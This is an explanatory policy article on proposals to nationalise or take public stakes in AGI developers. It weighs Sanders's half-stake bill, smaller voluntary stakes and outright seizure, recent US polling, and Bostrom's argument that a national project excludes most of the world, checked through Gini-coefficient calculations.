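# Nationalising AGI development: the arguments from inclusivity, equity and democratic legitimacy

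## What nationalising AGI development means

Nationalising the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) means transferring ownership or control of it, wholly or in large part, to one state. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, with large effects on the economy and on security. Definitions vary slightly. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) applies the term to systems that can automate complex knowledge work, which excludes manual jobs. Such differences matter little to the dispute over ownership, since even the narrower kind of system could do much of the work people are now paid to do.

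Supporters of nationalisation argue that AGI would affect everyone, so its development should be accountable to voters and everyone should receive a share of the proceeds. Opponents reply that a project belonging to one state would exclude nearly all of humanity, and might not be accountable to that state's own citizens either. The two sides often mean different things by "nationalisation", which can refer to anything from a small public shareholding to a secure government laboratory.

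### Who develops frontier AI today

Private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. In early December 2026, Zvi's newsletter issue *AI #197* named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Chinese developers are behind. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that President Trump told technology executives so in September. A boast from a politician is weak evidence, but Zvi also assumes that American firms' closed models have a large lead.

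No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project of its own. The United States comes nearest with the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project when it began. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing power and access to their models. The government is therefore using the companies' models for science, and FedScoop describes no effort to build a rival to them. The programme's funding is also uncertain, since both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

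Other states are heavily involved in AI but, as far as is publicly known, do not have frontier laboratories of their own. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes Gulf states building AI with their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and China pursuing AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project.

### Degrees of state control

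A state can gain influence over AI development in several ways, here in rising order of control.

1. Regulation. Owners and managers stay in place, and the state sets conditions on what they may build or release. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory reporting of incidents among the leading proposals in Congress that December. What the United States has so far is looser. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and the federal centre that assesses new models gets $10 million a year, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

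2. Contracts and orders. The state shapes a company's work as its customer, its licensor or its commander, and owns none of it. Partnerships like the Genesis Mission are at the gentle end. Washington has also experimented with taking a share of the revenue from strategic chip exports, which Kalash counts among the new public claims on the industry. At the hard end is the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 under which a US president can make private firms put the government's orders ahead of other customers'.

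3. A minority stake. The US government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, calculated in June 2026 that the $10 billion holding had grown to $50 billion. Kalash cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its equity, and that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian company, in return for public support.

4. A half or controlling stake. For frontier AI this exists only as a proposal, chiefly the half-stake plan of Senator Bernie Sanders, under which a US public fund would hold 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies.

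5. Full takeover. The state buys or seizes the companies outright. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for this on 30 October, on the ground that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. No state has done it to a frontier AI company, but takeovers in general are less of a relic than they sound. Dolan cites the Cornell professor Nicholas Mulder, who argues that a fourth wave of nationalisations in a century is under way and that governments have taken half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020.

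6. A new government project. Here the state builds its own organisation, whether or not private ones carry on beside it. The American precedent that Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, has in mind is the Tennessee Valley Authority. During the First World War President Wilson began a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals to make explosives. Henry Ford bid for the site in 1921, Congress turned him down, and the Authority later extended public control over the region's power.

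Real schemes can mix these. One forecast in the newsletter *Control Plane* describes a "joint venture between cloud providers, labs, and the government". Such a venture could combine contracts, shareholdings and government staff.

It is clearer to reserve "nationalisation" for cases in which ownership or control passes to the state at least in large part, and to call control through contracts, licences, minority stakes or orders "soft nationalisation". A half stake then counts as nationalisation, but the US government's stake in Intel does not. Kalash uses a much wider definition. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already started. He has a point about direction, since small holdings can grow, and Trump told *Fortune* that he "should have asked for more" from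 Intel. But under so wide a definition, nearly every government with an industrial policy has nationalised something, and the word no longer distinguishes a subsidy from a seizure. A "national project" is narrower than nationalisation, and means AGI development that a single government both owns and runs.

### Income, votes and command

An owner of a company can have a share of its profits, a vote on who directs it and, sometimes, control of its daily work. In AGI development, controlling the daily work means deciding which systems to train, who may use them and when to shut them down. The owners of a family business usually have all three, but in a large company they are divided among different people, and a state can hold any one of them without the others.

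The mildest case is giving the public only a share of the income. Alaska's Permanent Fund pays eligible residents a yearly dividend from investments funded by the state's natural resources, but the dividend gives them no say over how oil fields are run. Kalash wants public stakes in AI companies to work in much the same way. A separate fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the government would have no special power to direct what a model produces. The value of a claim on income also depends on the company's earnings, and Kalash warns that many leading AI companies are valued on future dominance while their present finances are uncertain.

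A share can give a government voting power but almost no income. Kim mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decision when public safety is at risk. One such share could block the release of a dangerous model without ever earning the public enough money to be worth distributing.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat elected to the US Senate in November 2026, asks for both. His campaign's AI platform, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), combines public ownership of half the equity with a yearly dividend to every American. It would also have the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the board seats at frontier AI companies. An owner with exactly half the votes can block any measure that needs a majority but cannot pass one alone, and Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asks only for representation equal to the other side's.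 With one more seat, the public's directors could replace the chief executive over everyone else's objection. Under El-Sayed's plan, a company's charter would reserve these seats for directors whom shareholders do not choose, so the public could in principle hold a board majority without owning any shares.

Even a majority of board seats would not give a government day-to-day control of AGI development. Directors hire the chief executive and approve large decisions, but they do not normally work alongside the engineers or control access to the systems. Officials could get that control through a full takeover, a government-run project or a sufficiently detailed emergency order, though the order would not give the state a share of the profits.

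An argument for one of these is therefore not yet an argument for the rest. Someone who wants AI's profits spread more widely needs a claim on income or a tax. Someone who wants voters to be able to slow the technology down needs votes or a regulator with strong enforcement powers. The fear that a government might turn AGI on its own citizens is mostly about command, and paying out dividends would neither create nor prevent that danger.

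### Inclusivity, equity and democratic legitimacy

Three standards recur in the arguments, and people often confuse them. Inclusivity is how many of the people affected have any part in ownership or decisions. Equity is how fairly a project distributes benefits, risks and influence. Decision-makers have democratic legitimacy when the people they decide for have authorised them and can hold them to account.

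Suppose Congress sets up a national AGI project by statute. Elected committees can question its director and cut off its money, and every American receives an equal share of its profits. For Americans, the project does well on both democratic legitimacy and the fair distribution of income. But a call-centre worker in Manila whose job the system eliminates has no vote in the United States and no share of the profits. Billions of people are in her position, so the project does badly on inclusivity. Suppose instead that the project pays every person on earth the same amount, but its director works in secret and nobody can dismiss him. The worker in Manila is better off and income is distributed more fairly than before, but the project now lacks democratic legitimacy for both her and Americans.

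Some people would say that ignoring the worker in Manila is itself a failure of legitimacy, because a decision that takes away her livelihood needs her authorisation too. Others hold that a government owes a vote only to the people it governs. If a national project fails, how badly it fails depends on which view is right.

Accountability also comes in degrees. El-Sayed's platform leaves open whether the public's directors would be appointed or elected. Elected directors would answer directly to voters, while directors appointed by a president would answer to them only indirectly, through the next presidential election, in which AI may be one of many issues.

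### From essays to elections, 2024–2026

The recent debate began with a forecast about national security that said little about democratic control or sharing the profits. On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and the United States had to stay ahead of China. Kannegieter replied that August that the timetable rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. The political predictions have so far proved less accurate than the technical ones. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the AI laboratories had not merged and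 the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for an AGI project, but he called the verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027–28 or later.

Public ownership of AI companies entered electoral politics in the summer of 2026, as a question of money and public control. By early June Sanders had called for public ownership of half of each big AI company, and Trump, after reports that officials had discussed voluntary share transfers with the companies, said there was "something very interesting" in the idea. El-Sayed, then in a contested primary, said in Gibbons's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (2026) that no other industry could change the social contract so deeply; his rivals proposed guardrails. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on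 AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and El-Sayed took Michigan's Senate seat by about 52% to 46%, according to WKAR's *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan Senate race, making history* (2026). An opinion article in The Business Times, *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, called the national result a mandate for stronger oversight of AI and cited El-Sayed's support for a 50% public stake. His win is weak evidence that voters support public ownership, because he built his campaign around universal health care, getting outside money out of elections and criticism of Israel, as Business Standard reported in *Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race, to become first Muslim senator*. In the first week of December Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, but public ownership was not among the leading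 proposals that the Associated Press listed for the new Congress. Trump can also veto any bill that Congress passes.

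## The case for national public ownership

Supporters of public ownership give four main reasons. They want voters to control decisions that company executives now make alone, and they think people in danger from AI should have a say in how companies handle that danger. They also argue that the public helped create AI models by writing the material used to train them, and that AI's profits should replace the wages people lose to it. The first two are reasons to give the public votes, and the last two are reasons to give it money. Sanders's half-stake plan is meant to provide both through a single block of shares.

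### Control over decisions and dangers

Sanders (2026) is mainly concerned with accountability. In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate speech of 1 June, he asked who will own and control the future, and said that the technology magnates "do not have the right to determine the future of humanity". An AI company's chief executive may soon have to decide whether to release a system that can do most office work, how fast to build its successor, and whether to stop. Those decisions would change the lives of people who never bought anything from the company. If a government made them, voters could remove it at the next election, but they cannot remove a chief executive. A company's directors can, but the dismissal may not last. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour.

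Sanders's argument largely holds even if no company stays dominant for long. If a rival overtakes OpenAI, the rival's executives will make the same decisions, and voters will have no more control over them than over Altman. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that dominance is brief, comparing the alarm over AI with the alarm over Facebook in the 2010s. Politicians wanted to treat Facebook as a public utility, and teenagers then lost interest in it.

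Ackerman argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI is dangerous. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He also attacks a draft law that Anthropic supports, under which regulators would block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make harm below it lawful.

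The argument from danger is that the public already carries the worst part of the risk from AI, without having agreed to it and without any say in how much risk companies take. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, but they keep their share of any gain, however large. If an AI system does more damage than its maker is worth, the victims bear the rest, because no court can make a bankrupt company pay them.

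Ackerman is unsure whether the laboratories are building a machine that could cause human extinction or committing fraud, and complains that outsiders cannot tell. That is a good reason to send public inspectors into the laboratories but a weaker reason to buy shares in them, since an owner who profits from a model has a motive to release it. A national owner would also represent only one country's voters, although a catastrophe could kill people anywhere.

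### What the public contributed and what it could lose

Sanders also claims that the companies already owe the public its shares. The Senate bill containing his plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes AI in its opening findings as a public resource whose value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence": books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations. Sanders argues that companies trained their models on this material without permission or payment, and that the public should share in the wealth a public resource produces.

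A collective claim of this kind is more practical than individual ones. Nobody can say how much a single recipe or forum post added to a model. Almost any one page adds close to nothing, yet there would be no model without the pages as a whole. Royalties for each author would be tiny and very expensive to calculate, whereas a public fund would pay everyone without that calculation.

Reason answers that all new technology borrows from the old and that "influence does not create ownership". This is a good reply to the claim that AI companies owe a vague debt to civilisation, since such a debt would entitle the state to a share of every business. The reply is weaker when the complaint is copying, because feeding an entire book into a training run goes beyond being influenced by it, and Reason concedes that the industry's use of intellectual property invites scrutiny. But if copying is the wrong,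 the companies owe compensation to the people whose work they copied. A novelist with twenty books in the training data would have a much larger claim than a neighbour who has published nothing, yet Sanders's fund would treat them alike.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related objection, reported in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He argues that Norway and Alaska built their public funds on natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas no government owned the text of the internet.

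The contribution argument also doesn't justify all of the plan. The plan would take half of some chipmakers and robot manufacturers, which may not have trained anything on anyone's writing. Engineers, investors and chip designers contributed too, and nothing about the training data shows that the public's contribution was worth half. Much of the data came from foreigners, who would get nothing. The argument therefore supports some payment to the public, but setting it at 50% is a political choice.

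The case for sharing profits rests on what AI could do to wages, which most people live on. If AI did most of their work, the money that employers now spend on wages would go to whoever owned the AI, so Sanders wants everyone to own a share of it. Ownership today is very concentrated. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans all have interests in AI and together hold more than $2.9 trillion, more than the poorest 59% of households combined.

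A fund of AI shares would also act as a kind of insurance. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the fund will pay most when people most need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares will be worth little, but most people will still have their jobs. The insurance could fail if competition between AI companies drove their prices so low that they earned little even while replacing workers.

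The lost wages are still mostly a forecast. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence, as of July, of widespread disruption to the labour market from AI. There is still a case for acting early, because once the jobs had gone, the owners of AI companies would be richer and better able to resist a transfer. But replacing lost wages does not require public ownership. Elon Musk, quoted in the bill's findings, favours a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque, which the government could fund from taxes.

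### How the half-stake plan would work

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes revenue from running AI data centres, making chips and other equipment for them, building advanced robots, and developing or selling models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. So the bill would cover much of the industry's supply chain as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, which is very little time for a company the size of Google. The two could not share directors, loans or joint ventures afterwards.

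Each company would then pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would pay nothing and own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but an investor who owned 10% of the company would now own 5%. The new shares would have to match the existing ones class by class. If the founders hold shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would get the same number of ten-vote shares, so the founders could not use their extra votes to keep control.

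Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe the government more shares whenever it issued new ones, including to its staff. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the government, sells new shares to investors for $10 billion. The Treasury's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, although the government put in nothing, and the existing private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. That would discourage companies from raising money, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still make losses and need enormous sums for computing power.

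An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would cast the public's shareholder votes. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Voters would have more control than they do now, but it would be indirect. They would elect the politicians who choose the commissioners, who would in turn choose the directors who supervise the executives.

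In his speech, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board. The bill does not set a number of seats. It requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more than half the board. In many companies, every share carries a vote on every seat, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The other shareholders would all have to vote the same way to tie with the government, and in a large listed company some shareholders never vote. In a company with a few big private investors who acted together, there could instead be a deadlock, which the bill has no rule for breaking.

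The public's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so at the expense of profit. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries about the effect of having directors with the same instructions on every board. US law forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies, because the companies might then coordinate. The bill also bans the commission from coordinating them, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

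The ban also creates a problem for the plan's supporters. Sanders said when he introduced the bill that Americans must be able to slow AI down (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival. The public's directors could solve this by making all the companies wait, but a court might well call that coordination between competitors. The bill has no exception for safety decisions, though Congress could add one.

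The bill has made little progress. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It had no cosponsors the next day, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. If it became law, the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

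### What each American would receive

A half stake in a company worth $1.4 trillion would be worth $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. That $2,000 is each person's share of the fund's capital, and nobody would receive it as a payment. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. For this one company, that is at most $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person.

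Sanders estimates that, across the whole industry, the fund would start with shares worth $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per person. People would receive the full amount only if Congress spent all of it on cheques. The bill also lets Congress use the money for health care, education, housing and the environment, and leaves the split to later legislation.

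Even $1,000 is a small fraction of a wage. To pay every American $20,000 a year under the same 5% rule, the fund would have to hold about $136 trillion, nearly twenty times Sanders's estimate. Congress could make larger payments by limiting them to people who had lost their jobs. That might be a better use of the money, but it would be unemployment insurance rather than a dividend for every citizen. The plan could replace wages only if AI companies became many times more valuable than they are now.

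The source of the cash is also unclear. The fund would receive whatever dividends the companies paid, and companies that make losses rarely pay any. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. A $700 billion holding could therefore produce almost no cash for years, unless the public's directors pressed the company to pay dividends out of money it would otherwise spend on computing power or safety research.

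Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing if AI turned out to be a bubble (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). He is right that the government would not have paid for the shares, but the payments depend on what the shares are worth. If the company in the example lost half its value, the yearly $100 would become $50. The $7 trillion estimate is also doubtful because it uses valuations from before the transfer, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could lawfully put other goals ahead of its profits.

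### Smaller stakes and outright seizure

The AI companies have offered the public something smaller. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people with no investments. Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan, according to Fortune (2026). The American Action Forum cites reports that OpenAI could donate shares, reportedly 5% of the company, to start the fund. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion, those shares would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American, and Sanders's 5% payout rule would give each person roughly $10 a year.

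Altman later met Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50%, according to people who knew about the conversation (Fortune, 2026). Sanders dismissed such offers as giving "5% of our profits" back to the government. This slightly understates their value, because a shareholder also gains when the company becomes more valuable. The better objection is that a donor chooses the size and terms of the gift. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggest that Altman might have less generous motives, such as winning Trump's friendship or government contracts.

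Trump's version is also voluntary. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts Sanders's compulsory tax with the stakes Trump has discussed, and calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

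Kalash's fund, whose votes would be capped or suspended, is the clearest case of a public stake meant only to spread income. How much income it spread would depend on the fund's size. It would do almost nothing to address Sanders's concern about accountability or Ackerman's about danger.

Some other governments already invest in AI companies, but mainly as industrial policy. The Congressional Research Service describes a £500 million British fund, launched in 2026, that backs domestic start-ups to make Britain less dependent on foreign AI. Chinese state funds have invested for more than a decade, often in return for a say in the companies' decisions. Neither government is claiming half of a company that already leads the world.

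Ackerman wants to go much further than Sanders. He would pay the owners nothing, which he made clear in his second article after many readers took his first column as a proposal for a bailout. One of them had pointed to the huge sums France paid owners when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

What public ownership achieves depends heavily on the price the government pays. Buying the whole of a $1.4 trillion company at market value would cost about $4,100 per American, in return for shares worth the same amount. The public would gain control but would be no richer unless the company later did better than investors had expected. A purchase at market value can therefore satisfy people who want accountability, but those who want to redistribute wealth, or to collect a debt for the training data,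 need the government to get the shares for less than market value or for free.

Taking AI companies without paying for them is legally much harder. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the government's power to put its orders ahead of other customers' does not give it ownership of a company. Under Ackerman's proposal, the government might gain control of the laboratories by emergency order, but it would need another way to acquire the shares. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and a takeover would hand their systems to the government that runs it.

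### What Americans have told pollsters

The half-stake plan is popular in the one poll that asked about it directly. Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, and Gizmodo reports that 69% supported the plan. Schena (2026) paraphrases the question as whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, so respondents were supporting a compulsory transfer of a specific size. But the question as Schena gives it mentions no costs, such as losses for people whose pensions hold the same shares. The Next Web also warns that survey wording can affect the answers.

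Support may be lower when a poll proposes that the public run AI as well as own it. The Center for Strategic Politics asked Democratic voters in September about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. According to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), whose author commissioned the poll, a supermajority wanted it for health care and the electricity grid, and a slight majority for railways. For AI, the article claims only that far more people were in favour than against, which suggests that many were undecided. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) presents the same poll as a sign that public ownership can help win elections, but a poll of one party's voters cannot show much about a general election.

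A third poll found strong support for regulation but did not cover ownership. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes a survey of 1,002 registered US voters on 15–18 May. 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. But slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). A voter with those opinions could support Sanders, or could want a strict regulator and no public shares.

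All three polls surveyed only Americans, so they provide some evidence that the people who would own a half stake would consent to it, but no evidence about the views of anyone else it would affect.

### Whether taxes and regulation would do as much

The government could pursue all of these aims without owning any shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, has proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs. A regulator could block dangerous models, and a court or a licensing scheme could make companies pay for training data.

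As a way of raising money, taking shares has one advantage over taxing profits, because shares can be valuable before a company makes a profit. Founders can become very rich while their company reports losses, since investors pay for what they expect it to earn later. A profits tax collects nothing in those years, whereas a transfer of half the shares gives the fund half the value of those expected earnings at once. But a broad profits tax would also cover companies in which the fund holds no shares. If AI becomes cheap, much of the gain may go to such companies, including banks, retailers and law firms that use AI in place of staff.

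A seat on the board gives the public some powers over a company that regulators usually lack. A director can learn about a project while it is still being planned, object to something no rule covers, and help replace a reckless chief executive. Regulators could get much of the same information by placing inspectors inside the laboratories. They could also set the same rules for every developer, including small ones and foreign ones that sell in the United States, without having to win a vote against private shareholders. When the danger comes from companies racing each other, a common rule is a better remedy than trying to persuade each board separately.

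Public ownership could also weaken regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a fund would tie the public interest to the companies' share prices, though it does not oppose one outright. If the chipmaker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double, so the fund's managers would want to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Governments would have reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. DeHaven adds that the federal government buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and could not stay neutral while it owned them.

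Sanders's supporters have a partial answer. A government that taxes profits already gains when companies grow, and that is no reason to stop taxing them. The bill also requires the public's directors to consider safety and workers as well as solvency. But owning half of a company gives the government a much larger interest in its success than taxing its profits does, and a yearly cheque would make that interest obvious to voters. If a safety delay cut the value of AI shares by a tenth, Sanders's $1,000 payment would fall by about $100, and the politicians who had supported the delay would have to explain why.

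This is a serious problem for a plan meant to let the public slow AI down, because the plan would pay the public more when AI companies grow faster. A non-voting fund alongside an independent regulator would put more distance between profiting from AI companies and regulating them, though the voters who received the payments would still elect the politicians who oversaw the regulator. This arrangement would also need Congress to pass strong safety rules, which it has not done. Sanders can fairly object that rules protect nobody until they exist. But his own plan also depends on Congress, which would have to take half of the industry's shares as well as restrain it.

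## The case that a national project excludes most of the world

Sanders wants the American public to own half of the big AI companies. A year earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argued in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that people who want the United States to nationalise AGI development for the sake of inclusivity, equity and democratic legitimacy should consider that this would exclude 95.8% of the world's population and every other country. He prefers open global investment (OGI), in which regulated companies build AGI and investors anywhere can buy their shares. Bostrom was objecting to full national ownership, but a half stake raises the same problem in a weaker form.

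### Bostrom's premises

The argument has four steps.

1. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its nominal GDP (the value of everything countries produce, converted at market exchange rates).

2. A US national project would belong to Americans alone. The other 95.8% of people, whose countries produce 74% of world output, would have no ownership and no influence. After adjusting for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries, those countries produce 85% of world output.

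3. Under OGI, anyone who could afford shares and had access to a broker or bank could take part. Many people would do so indirectly, through pension funds, index funds or their government's investment fund.

4. Even if every American had an equal part in the national project, ownership would be more unequal across the world than share ownership probably is.

Bostrom concludes that an open investment structure is "arguably" fairer and more representative of the world than anything a single country owns.

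The figures in the first step are still accurate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 342.6 million Americans in a world of 8.2 billion, or 4.2%. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, an infographic based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections, shows the United States producing $31.8 trillion of the world's $123.6 trillion, or 26%. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the US share at 14.6% after adjusting for purchasing power, so the 85% figure is also right. The output figures add little to an argument about fairness, because nobody deserves a larger say for living in a country that produces more. They matter more for politics, because the excluded countries could afford to resist the project or build a rival.

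The second step is correct about ownership but too strong about influence. Foreign governments could still ban or regulate the project's products on their own territory, and could bargain with Washington. Bostrom lists both as ways for them to influence AGI companies under OGI, and neither depends on who owns the developer. Both would be weak against a project that didn't need foreign customers, such as one doing mostly military research.

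The third step depends on having money to invest, and a large part of humanity has none. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and asks "compared to what?" The reply is reasonable, because he claims only that OGI would do better than a national project. But a call-centre worker in Manila with no savings could be no better off under OGI than under a national project. OGI would help her only if somebody, such as a Philippine public fund or a charity, bought shares on her behalf.

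### Where the figure of 0.96 comes from

For the fourth step, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person holds everything.

The coefficient comes from a graph called the Lorenz curve. Suppose ten people have ten coins between them. The curve shows the share of the coins held by the poorest person, then by the poorest two together, and so on up to all ten. If each person has one coin, the poorest half hold half the coins, and the curve is a straight diagonal from bottom left to top right. If two people have five coins each and the other eight have none, the curve stays at zero for the first 80% of people and then climbs steeply to 100%.

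Make the graph one unit wide and one unit high, and call the area under the curve B. The Gini coefficient is

G = 1 − 2B.

The area under the diagonal is one half, so perfect equality gives a Gini of 0. When two people out of ten hold everything, the area under the Lorenz curve, B, is a triangle with a base of 0.2 and a height of 1, so B is 0.1 and the Gini is 0.8.

A national project has the same shape. If a share p of the world's people own everything in equal parts and everybody else owns nothing, the triangle has a base of p, its area is p/2, and

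G = 1 − p.

Americans are 4.2% of the world, so G = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96.

### How firm the comparison is

The figure for open shareholding is much less certain. Bostrom starts from the Gini coefficient of world wealth, which Credit Suisse put at 0.889 in 2022. He then raises it because rich people own a larger part of the world's shares than of its total wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares. He guesses that the coefficient for world share ownership is "perhaps approaching 0.90-0.92", and acknowledges that standard databases do not measure it precisely.

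Bostrom's formula makes it possible to test the guess, and several other things about his argument, with calculations that are not in his paper. Suppose a share h of the world's people own any shares at all, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g. The Lorenz curve is flat for everyone else, and the result is

G = 1 − h(1 − g).

Wealth inequality among Americans is a rough stand-in for g. The bank UBS put its Gini at 0.77 for the end of 2025, according to the news outlet The Insider. With g at 0.77, Bostrom's range of 0.90 to 0.92 would require 35% to 43% of everyone alive to own some shares, including through pensions. If only 18% did, open shareholding would have the same Gini as the American national project, about 0.96, and below 18% it would be more unequal. Shares are held more unequally than wealth, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

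Bostrom's comparison is with present ownership, and on that basis his ranking is quite possibly wrong. Present ownership may be too harsh a test of OGI, though, because OGI could bring in investors who own nothing today.

The ranking can also change with the choice of measure. According to Bostrom, the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its shares. In a national project that Americans owned equally, no 1% of humanity could own more than about 24% of it (1 divided by 4.2, the percentage of people who are American). Someone who mainly fears a very rich few owning AGI should therefore prefer the national project, even if its Gini is higher. Bostrom claims only that nationalisation looks more unequal "by at least one common measure".

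### Giving a small part of the proceeds to the world

The figure of 0.96 assumes that Americans would keep all the money. If the project instead divided a share s of its proceeds equally among everyone on earth, including Americans, and Americans divided the rest equally among themselves, the Gini would be

G = (1 − s)(1 − p).

The shared part is distributed equally, so the Gini falls in proportion to what the project gives away. The project would have to share about 4% of its proceeds to lower the Gini from 0.958 to 0.92, and about 6% to lower it to 0.90. A fairly small transfer would therefore remove the whole advantage of open shareholding, on Bostrom's own measure and estimates.

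Each recipient would get very little. Suppose the project paid out $350 billion a year, as Sanders's fund might. Sharing 4% to 6% of that with the whole world would give each person between $1.70 and $2.60 a year, and would lower each American's payment from about $1,020 to between $960 and $980. An extra $2 a year would not make up for being left out of AGI. The Gini gap closes so easily because open shareholding is itself extremely unequal and gives most people next to nothing.

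### Equality among Americans and equality in the world

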